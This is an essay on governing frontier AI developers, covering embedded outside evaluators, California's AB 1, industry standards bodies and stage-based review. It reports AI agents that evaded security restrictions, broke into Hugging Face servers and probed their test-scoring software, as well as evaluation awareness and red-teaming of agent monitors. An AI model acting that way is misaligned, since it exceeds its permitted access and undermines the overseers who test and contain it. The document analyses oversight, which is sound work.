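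Supporters of supervision can reply that the lack of a measure is a better argument against fixed rules than against flexible oversight. Supervisors can also do much of their work without one. Bank supervisors focus on whether a firm has sound ways of finding and managing its own risks. An AI supervisor could likewise notice that a company ignores its safety team or has stopped investigating alerts.

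This reply justifies investigating a company better than it justifies stopping a product. An official needs little reason to ask for a document, but an official who delays a product worth billions of dollars has to explain how much risk is too much. A well-run company can also follow a careful process and still build something dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore proposes combining supervision with minimum federal standards, which the regulator would revise regularly as it learned more. Scheduled reviews would remain the main way to check whether companies meet them, so even this plan for continuous oversight depends partly on the kind of standard that auditors need.

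### Discretion can be abused

An official who can delay a launch for loosely defined reasons might also do so for bad ones, such as punishing a company that has annoyed the government. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the American government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. Supervisors may also be too lenient if they come to share the company's point of view.

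Britain has had a similar argument over an amendment to its cyber security bill. The government tabled it on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, with the stated aim of understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Consultation and detailed rules were to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complained that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect companies and require tests, and that Parliament would have only about a day to scrutinise it.

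Supporters of supervision answer that governments already use discretion over AI, under even fewer constraints. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria". *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) also describes the present American system as ad hoc, with voluntary vetting and the White House making the final decisions. A law could at least specify who may intervene and on what grounds. Under the blueprint, only senior officials in named posts could issue an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent.

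That would restrain formal orders, but supervisors seldom use their formal powers. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed took about 1,540 supervisory actions against the largest firms it oversaw, according to figures from Eisenbach and colleagues. About 1,500 were confidential written demands to correct a problem, and only about 20 were formal actions of the kind the Fed usually makes public. An AI developer might likewise postpone a launch after an informal request from its supervisor, and a court would then have no order to review. Supervisors would need to keep a record of such requests, and someone outside the agency would need to read it.

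### Does government have the expertise?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the American body best placed to do this work. Its budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for assessing models systematically. Developers can also pay far more than governments usually do. Wills accepts that governments may not match those salaries but thinks some talented people would take less money for a job with real influence over the technology.

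Britain offers some evidence that a government can build a strong technical team fairly quickly. Its AI Security Institute was founded in 2023, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes it as an internationally recognised centre of expertise. But the institute is not a regulator. It relies on companies' cooperation and cannot compel them to act when its assessment differs from theirs.

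The United States could start by enlarging CAISI, which OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that the government use the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, and expects the number of examinations to strain the government more than their difficulty. Supervisors would also learn from daily contact with a developer things that outsiders cannot read about. However, a new agency would have to make its first decisions before it had learned much, and it might not have several quiet years with a frontier developer to gain experience.

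## The case for outside evaluators working permanently inside the company

A new government agency would need time to learn how a frontier developer works, but a few private organisations already employ people who could start sooner. Supporters of embedded evaluators want each developer to give these people permanent desks and access to the same internal systems as its own staff. The evaluators would test safeguards, question engineers and publish what they found. They could not give the company orders unless a law or contract allowed it, so their influence would depend largely on who paid attention to their findings.

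### What the chief executives promised

The proposal became central to the debate in September 2026. Soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, the heads of several AI companies said that development needed to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on how to do this. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, access badges and company laptops, so that they could monitor its safety practices. Unlike other parts of the plan, this did not need the cooperation of rival companies or governments, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to it.

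Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's promise as an ongoing arrangement, so it is less clear how long evaluators would stay at OpenAI.

Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, but this does not oblige their companies to admit evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026, also cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the industry's calls for embedded evaluators. By December 2026, Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise with a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

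### Two early trials

METR had already worked inside both companies. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming (attacking to find faults) some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The exercise revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that an evaluator working through an API would probably have missed it.

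One person could not cover much in three weeks. The exercise examined whether the monitors captured agents' actions and detected harmful behaviour. Charnock and colleagues found no mention in METR's account of a test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. This gap is significant because OpenAI's handling of its June alarm failed at that stage.

METR's second engagement followed the Hugging Face intrusion. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved. They had planned to stay two days but stayed six. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used to communicate. Nobody could read all that in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This cost roughly $400,000 in model usage fees.

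The investigators concluded that a main reason for the agents' behavior was that they were trying to understand how the software that scored their tests worked. But the investigators could not question the model involved, so they had to infer its reasons from what it had already written. They also lacked direct access to relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. When the first set of transcripts proved limited, they had to ask the company for a fuller one.

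These trials are good evidence that a developer can let outsiders in and that the outsiders can find things its own staff have missed. They provide less evidence about a permanent presence, since neither team stayed long. The Anthropic exercise might have prevented an incident, but nobody can tell whether one would have happened without it. The OpenAI investigation began after the damage had occurred.

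### What evaluators gain by being inside

Charnock and colleagues consider deeper access to sensitive information the main benefit of embedding evaluators, and argue that working on the premises also makes this access safer. To let a remote evaluator examine a model closely, a company may have to send access credentials over the internet. An attacker who broke into the evaluator's network could then steal the model's weights or remove its safety controls. An evaluator who works in a secure room on a company laptop creates less of this risk, but will also see and overhear more of the company's secrets.

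Evaluators working inside the company can test its internal systems directly. If the developer instead built a copy for outsiders to test remotely, they would have to trust that the copy matched the original, and the company would have to update it every time engineers changed a model's tools or permissions.

Evaluators on site can also follow up on surprises more easily. If an engineer's explanation does not match a log, evaluators can ask someone else that afternoon. Employees may also mention worries in conversation that they would not put in writing or have not raised with management. For anyone trying to find out whether a company is safe, these conversations are one of the better reasons to be on site, though Charnock and colleagues list them among the risks for developers because they may reveal confidential information.

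Most of these advantages come from deep access, so a visiting team with the same access would share them. A permanent team would also know what is normal at the company, and it would already have its contracts, permissions and working relationships when something went wrong. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a team that already knew OpenAI's systems could have spent less time working out how the company had put together the data.

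### What they would examine

Charnock and colleagues would start with risks from a company's internal use of AI, because these are urgent and hard to assess from outside. They want evaluators to examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they reliably behave as their developers intend.

To assess monitoring, evaluators would find out what share of agents' activity the company exempts from checks and test how reliably the monitors catch harmful behaviour, including behaviour that an agent tries to hide. They would also track what happens to alarms, perhaps measuring how long each one waits for a human reviewer and how many a filter discards before anyone sees them. The Anthropic trial suggests that evaluators can already do the technical part of this work, but the human part remains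 untested.

Limits on agents matter when monitoring fails. Evaluators would test whether agents can escape their sandboxes or obtain data or computing power that their tasks do not require. Anthropic reports that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents, while OpenAI requires isolation for any work that runs model-written or other untrusted code. An evaluator could check whether the agents outside a sandbox do anything that calls for stronger containment. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded team that had tried such an assessment when they wrote. Companies may resist it because a description of their defences would help an attacker.

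Alignment is the hardest of these subjects to study from outside, because the evidence may disappear before a model is finished. In one training run for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A model can also learn during training to stop showing earlier signs of misbehaviour. Someone who tests only the final version would then miss those signs, but an embedded evaluator could examine versions from the middle of training.

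Companies' own checks can miss problems too. Anthropic reviews its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power, but it acknowledges that some faulty environments got through and that it has not measured how well the review works. Its automated alignment tests also found no severe problem in an experimental model, even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

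Evaluators could also ask a developer's researchers whether they expect current alignment methods to still work in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. The answers would only be forecasts, but they would come from people who had seen the next models.

### Fixed, flexible or continuous

An embedded assessment may last for a fixed period, for as long as the questions require, or indefinitely. A fixed period is simplest to arrange and suits a trial such as METR's three weeks at Anthropic, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. The OpenAI investigation had some flexibility, and without it the team would have left after a third of the days it needed.

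Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, mainly because AI capabilities are advancing fast. Findings about monitoring can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing both the monitors and the agents. Permanent evaluators could follow these changes and investigate new concerns as they arise. They could also check months later whether a fix still works, which a team that leaves after writing its report cannot do. A serious incident or a major change would still prompt a separate, targeted investigation.

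Where a company cannot yet support this, Charnock and colleagues would accept repeated visits of flexible length, with extra ones after important events, but only as an interim measure. Their argument is convincing for software that changes every week, but less so for slower-moving subjects, such as who has the authority to approve a release. The case for continuous assessment also rests on reasoning from short trials, since nobody had completed a long one.

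### From a finding to a decision

Continuous access would do little for the public if the evaluators rarely reported. Charnock and colleagues want them to publish a detailed report at least every three months. It would state what they examined, what they found and on what evidence, how uncertain they were, and which of their earlier recommendations the company had not acted on. California and Illinois require summaries every three months, but those come from the company.

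The developer would see each report before publication and could remove sensitive information under narrowly defined rules. The evaluators would keep editorial control. If a removal affected their conclusions, they would tell readers.

Evaluators inside the company would also need the right to ask for more than it had planned to show them. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer grant every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluators. A record of refusals would also be informative. An evaluator who had asked for the same log four times without receiving it could at least publish that fact.

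Quarterly reports are too slow for serious problems. The Hugging Face intrusion began less than two weeks after OpenAI's June alarm. To handle urgent concerns, Charnock and colleagues recommend that each company make one senior employee formally accountable for dealing with the evaluators' findings. If that person did not resolve a serious concern, the evaluators would take it to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would publish a plan stating which recommendations it accepted, followed by regular progress reports.

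All these people are part of the company's governance. As the arrangements mature, Charnock and colleagues would add a government body for particularly serious concerns that everyone else had failed to address. Until then, an evaluator who believed a test had to stop immediately could only try to persuade someone at the company to stop it.

### Conditions for credible evaluators

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They want every frontier company to embed evaluators, and they set five minimum conditions:

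- The evaluating organisation must be independent. Frontier companies may not own or govern it or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on what it finds.
- Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak promptly to the board, and companies may redact reports only for a limited time and to protect such things as privacy, security and intellectual property.
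- Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after a critical report.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Companies may make exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

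The investigation at OpenAI would probably have failed the last of these conditions, because the team had no direct access to relevant infrastructure data. The second may be hard for anyone to meet soon, since few organisations are qualified. Several of the signatories lead organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain work if companies agreed. Their enthusiasm for embedding should therefore be treated with some caution, though most of the conditions would make an evaluator's job more demanding or protect it from the company's influence.

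The signatories also ask companies to treat embedded evaluators as an addition to other oversight. They still want more public disclosure and broader access for independent researchers, who can look for things that neither a company nor its evaluators thought to check.

### Why private evaluators and not officials

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the United States should empower private organisations to station evaluators permanently inside AI companies, instead of sending government evaluators. They would investigate incidents and monitor each developer as an organisation. A few evaluators would read the company's internal messages, examine its logs, sit in its cafeteria and ask to speak to executives. They would also be able to contact government agencies directly, because the best time to intervene may be when the company is deciding how to train a model, long before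 there is a product to test.

Leicht thinks the American government lacks the expertise for this work, whereas private evaluators are among the best in the field and can hire quickly. They have also worked with the developers before. Safety researchers talk to them freely, but might say less if someone from an intelligence agency joined the conversation.

Another argument for using a private organisation is that it could work for whichever office ends up in charge of AI policy. Several departments in Washington want control, and nobody knows which will win. If the government builds a team inside a department that loses, the team may lose its influence as well.

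Leicht also thinks permanent embedding is too intrusive for a government to do directly. The Chinese Communist Party places political officials in private companies, and Americans have good reason not to copy that practice. A private evaluator would put some distance between the government and the people with deep access to a company.

Private evaluators may not be that distant from the government. They would act on its requests and could phone an official about what they saw, so a company might treat them much as it would treat government inspectors. The argument that private evaluators are more skilled is stronger, but it may not last if the American government builds its own technical team, as Britain has. For the next year or two, though, private evaluators may be the only people available.

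There are also few outside evaluators. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research approaching that point and others covering narrower subjects. A government that relied on one organisation would have no alternative if that organisation made a serious mistake.

Leicht's plan could start without a new law. The White House would tell developers that it expected them to admit evaluators, and they would probably agree because they would fear the consequences of refusing. After an incident, an official would call the company's chief executive and ask them to let investigators in. Written agreements, government contracts and eventually legislation could follow. Leicht would prefer a law from the start and concedes that governing by phone call is objectionable, but did not expect Congress to act in time.

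The weakness of this route is that it relies on the same vaguely limited power over AI companies that Londono criticises. An administration that can get evaluators admitted with a phone call could get one it disliked removed the same way.

### Access that a company can withdraw

Without even informal outside pressure on the company to keep them, evaluators stay only as long as it wants them. It could end the arrangement outright or, less visibly, close one system to them, answer their questions slowly or let a contract run out. Competition is intense, and ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards stock-market listings, although OpenAI had put its own off beyond 2026. A damaging report could be very expensive for a company preparing to list. A company that welcomes one kind of outside check may still refuse another, as Anthropic did when it turned down a British safety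 review in the same month as Amodei's promise.

A voluntary system can also put the more open companies at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies that host evaluators run legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. An evaluator's notes may end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that a security consultant had prepared. A clause allowing developers to withdraw before the evaluators publish might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company leave just when a report was most needed.

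Supporters can make it harder for a company to end evaluators' access. A company that has publicly promised access would have to explain why it withdrew it. Readers who expect a report every three months will notice if one does not appear. Contracts can settle access and legal protection in advance, and independent funding would let evaluators keep working after a company removed them. None of this would stop a company that feared the evaluators' findings more than criticism for removing them.

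The objection therefore holds for the arrangements that existed at the end of 2026, but not for embedding evaluators in general, because a legislature can make access compulsory. Leicht adds that evaluators with a government mandate could be more confrontational, since they would no longer need the company's goodwill to stay.

### California's ASSURE Act

California may be the first place to try this. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) discusses the state's September laws on independent verification organisations and AI auditors in the context of AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would go considerably further than those laws.

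Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill, AB 1, as a stronger version of SB 53. The state would assign embedded evaluators to every large frontier developer, meaning one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) calls the evaluators third-party auditors, so the arrangement would use outsiders, as Leicht's does, but with the backing of a statute. Because the state would choose the evaluators, they would have less reason to please the company than an auditor in Illinois has.

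The spending threshold is also a useful change from SB 53's revenue test. A company that kept its best models for internal use might earn little from customers but spend heavily on research, and the new test would still cover it. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill would apply to models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the amount in the American texts compared earlier.

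AB 1 would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, as a catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan notes that nobody is sure whether the Hugging Face intrusion met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. AB 1 would clearly cover such events and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Evaluators already inside the company would be well placed to notice an incident the company had failed to report.

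The California Office of Emergency Services would have the power to stop work. It could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. These could include an order to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If evaluators saw a dangerous test continuing and the company ignored them, a public body would have the authority to end it, which would supply much of what the voluntary arrangements lack. How well this worked would depend on how quickly the warning reached the office and whether anyone there could judge it.

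A companion bill, SB 27, would let the same office act before an incident. Developers would report monthly how they divided their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The office could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, or delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research.

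California's attorney general supports both bills. Mowshowitz reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1 and that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it. Mowshowitz also supports AB 1 but expects the legislature to fix technical problems in it first.

A federal law could still override AB 1. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act would bar states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years, which could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements. If the FRONTIER Act displaced AB 1 instead, evaluators would lose their California mandate, but licensed ones would have a federal right to enter the largest companies.

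## The case for light or stage-based review

California's AB 1 would place outsiders inside a company while its engineers were still experimenting. Critics of standing oversight think research is the wrong thing to watch, because training a model rarely hurts anyone and many experiments never become products. Officials who follow all of a company's research will spend much of their time on work that was never dangerous, and they may slow that research down. These critics would rather authorities act only where harm is most likely.

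Some supporters of lighter review would regulate only what people do with AI. Others would review models at set stages, such as just before release, and the head of Google DeepMind wants an industry body to run those reviews.

### Regulating uses and harms

A request to find flaws in software may come from its owner or from a thief, and the model often can't distinguish between them. Supporters of use-based regulation conclude that the law should deal with the thief, and with businesses that use AI in risky settings. Much of that law already exists. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, and victims can often sue. Such laws apply to companies of every size and don't need rewriting whenever training methods change.

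California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar reasoning when he vetoed a broad frontier AI bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. He has since signed several laws aimed at developers and their auditors, so he evidently no longer considers this a reason not to regulate developers.

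The federal government has stayed closer to the use-based view. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, declares that the administration will not "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It creates no new offence, but tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud.

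Liability could also make developers more careful without an inspector. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to prevent it, and it knows its own systems well enough to choose the cheapest effective precautions. Researchers could still try anything that didn't hurt people.

The threat of a lawsuit works best when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for. No developer could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed thousands of people, and a bankrupt company can't pay at all, so the threat is least effective at preventing the most serious harms.

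The Hugging Face intrusion also shows that use-based rules, though a reasonable answer to misuse by customers, deal poorly with accidents inside a developer. No customer misused a product in that case. The main federal computer-crime law mostly punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. Hugging Face might have a civil claim, but a victim first has to know whom to sue, and OpenAI did not immediately acknowledge its part.

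### One national rule, and the race with China

Some opponents object mainly to the number of governments attempting oversight. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's 2026 laws on AI auditors and verification organisations. According to Xinhua, it argued that the laws would create a separate Californian regime for audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing. The National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order* likewise calls on Congress to replace a "conflicting patchwork" of state laws with one federal standard.

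A developer that sells the same model in every state has good reason to worry about facing fifty sets of rules. Its safety staff could spend their time reformatting one risk assessment for several regulators. So far, the state laws are more alike than this worry suggests, but their audit requirements already differ.

Fragmentation is an argument for a single rule, though, and that rule could be very strict. OpenAI supported both California laws that the Business Software Alliance opposed, and on the same day urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Congress could also override the differing state laws without requiring much in their place.

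Trump pushed back when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. The White House's main concern is China, and ABC News reports that it does not want the United States to lose its lead. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the administration has also made clear that it does not see the kind of risks the industry warns about.

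Amodei had already answered part of this objection. He wrote that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody knows how large the American lead is or how much a given check would reduce it. The objection is also much stronger against a long halt to training than against an evaluator who reads logs while work continues.

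### Voluntary review before release

The June order also sets up a light form of stage-based review. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
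3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems.

Every step is optional for the company, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval for AI models. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues,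 2026).

By early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models, as Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than the order's wording suggests. Sexton describes an American system in which the White House makes the final decisions. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a review, even a voluntary one.

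A review like this takes up a limited part of the company's time and exposes fewer of its secrets to outsiders than a resident team would. It also needs fewer experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The association's members bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

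The depth of review can then match the risk. The Forum suggests that if a model is far from any dangerous capability, outsiders may only need to confirm that the developer's own tests were sound. If a model is near or past a threshold, they might also use their own methods and attack its safeguards. The Forum's members have an interest in choosing when outsiders come in, but assessors are in short supply, and a permanent team at every developer would make the shortage worse.

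### OpenAI's three stages

A company can also apply stage-based review to itself. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

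During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Internal deployment, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk, removes much of the containment. Employees start using the model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

Before approving that step, reviewers check whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves in the same situations. OpenAI also adds the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it has in place for public users.

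More safety tests follow before release. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers, and its staff review the alerts the model set off during internal use. This is one of the better arguments for stage-based review, because internal use gives release reviewers evidence from real work that a laboratory test could not supply.

Decisions about safeguards remain inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may accept or reject them. A board committee oversees those decisions. An outsider brought in to test a finished model would see the result of the earlier reviews but would have had no part in them.

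### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would move pre-release review to an outside body funded by the industry. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes that a new body set thresholds on a series of tests. Any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone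 could deploy it in the American market.

The body in Hassabis's plan would test for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. It would update the tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and eventually write its own and keep them secret from developers. Independent experts would sit on its board. The plan is light only while the danger stays limited, because if it grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

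Amodei preferred a government agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The White House was more interested in the FINRA model. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing one of this kind, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

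Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, news emerged that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight because a draft executive order had not won enough support within the administration.

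*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch the tentatively named body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce them.

Without government backing, the body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. A brokerage firm generally has to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, and FINRA can fine or expel it. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body and keep operating. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Companies must also have a duty to fix what the testers find, and someone has to be clearly responsible for each part of the job. A voluntary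 body could still produce the shared tests that auditors and supervisors lack, which may be its most useful contribution.

### Who sets the trigger?

All these reviews start with a trigger, and the choice of trigger determines what they miss.

| Scheme | What starts a review | Who sets the threshold | What a bad result can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | A planned release of a model with advanced cyber capabilities | The NSA director | Nothing, since the review is voluntary |
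| Hassabis's standards body | A planned release of a model that reaches set test scores | The standards body | Nothing at first; later, deployment in the United States |
| OpenAI's own reviews | A move to the next stage, or a capability that reaches a set level | OpenAI | The next stage, or further training |

A company can't easily train its model to pass a classified test, but outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would escape review.

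A company that chooses its own triggers can set them too high or leave them unchanged for too long. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Quarterly updates of the kind Hassabis suggests would help.

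Triggers based on capability avoid one problem with computing thresholds, which can treat two equally capable models differently. But a company knows roughly how much computing power a model will use before training begins, while it learns what the model can do only by testing it. Someone therefore has to examine the model before anyone can know that a review is due.

### Who notices?

The developer is usually the first to notice a dangerous capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework for cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without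 a person guiding each step.

OpenAI made both judgements itself. It deserves credit for publishing its suspicion early, and it had already slowed some of its training by then. A company in more of a hurry could have run fewer tests or waited for firmer evidence. Under the June order, such a company could also choose not to ask the government whether its model was covered.

Even an honest developer can fail to notice when a model crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's results, and that scoring methods may be biased without anyone noticing. It recommends that outsiders consider repeating tests whose results fall close to a threshold. That is sensible advice, but outsiders can follow it only if they learn that a result was close.

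### When risk builds before a trigger

A review tied to release would have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. That model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and OpenAI had not rated it "Critical", since Astra was the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models rated "Critical", whether or not a release is planned. A model could therefore break into another company's servers without reaching the level at which the framework required those safeguards.

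OpenAI's reasons for keeping tight control over research support the same conclusion. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, models at this stage have not finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. All of this happens before the review for internal deployment.

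The policies OpenAI wrote for regulators had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

### Moving the trigger earlier

Supporters of stage-based review can reply that the stages were in the wrong place. A company or a government could require a review before training starts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases but admits it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

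An earlier review might well have helped in July. The agents exchanged messages and reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. A reviewer who examined the sandbox before the run began could have asked what that service was connected to. METR found similarly technical weaknesses during its three weeks at Anthropic, which suggests that skilled outsiders don't need to be there permanently to find them.

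This is a good reply, but it makes the approach less light. A company that trains several models at once would face reviews before each run, at intervals during it, before internal use, before release and after any serious incident, so it might have few weeks without one.

OpenAI now supplements stage-based reviews by monitoring everything its frontier models produce during research and internal use, because a model can change or escape its sandbox between reviews. So even a stage-based system involves some continuous monitoring. Supporters of light review would leave this monitoring to the company's own employees. Outsiders would learn what those employees had seen at the next review, if the company chose to share it.

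## How nuclear power, banking, aviation, medicines and meat are inspected

Other dangerous industries have had to decide how much checking to leave to a company's own employees. American practice ranges from slaughterhouses, which can't legally operate without government inspection, to small accounting firms, which may be inspected once in three years. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking, meat and drug manufacturing as precedents for putting outsiders inside AI companies, but inspectors in these industries do very different jobs.

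### Nuclear power

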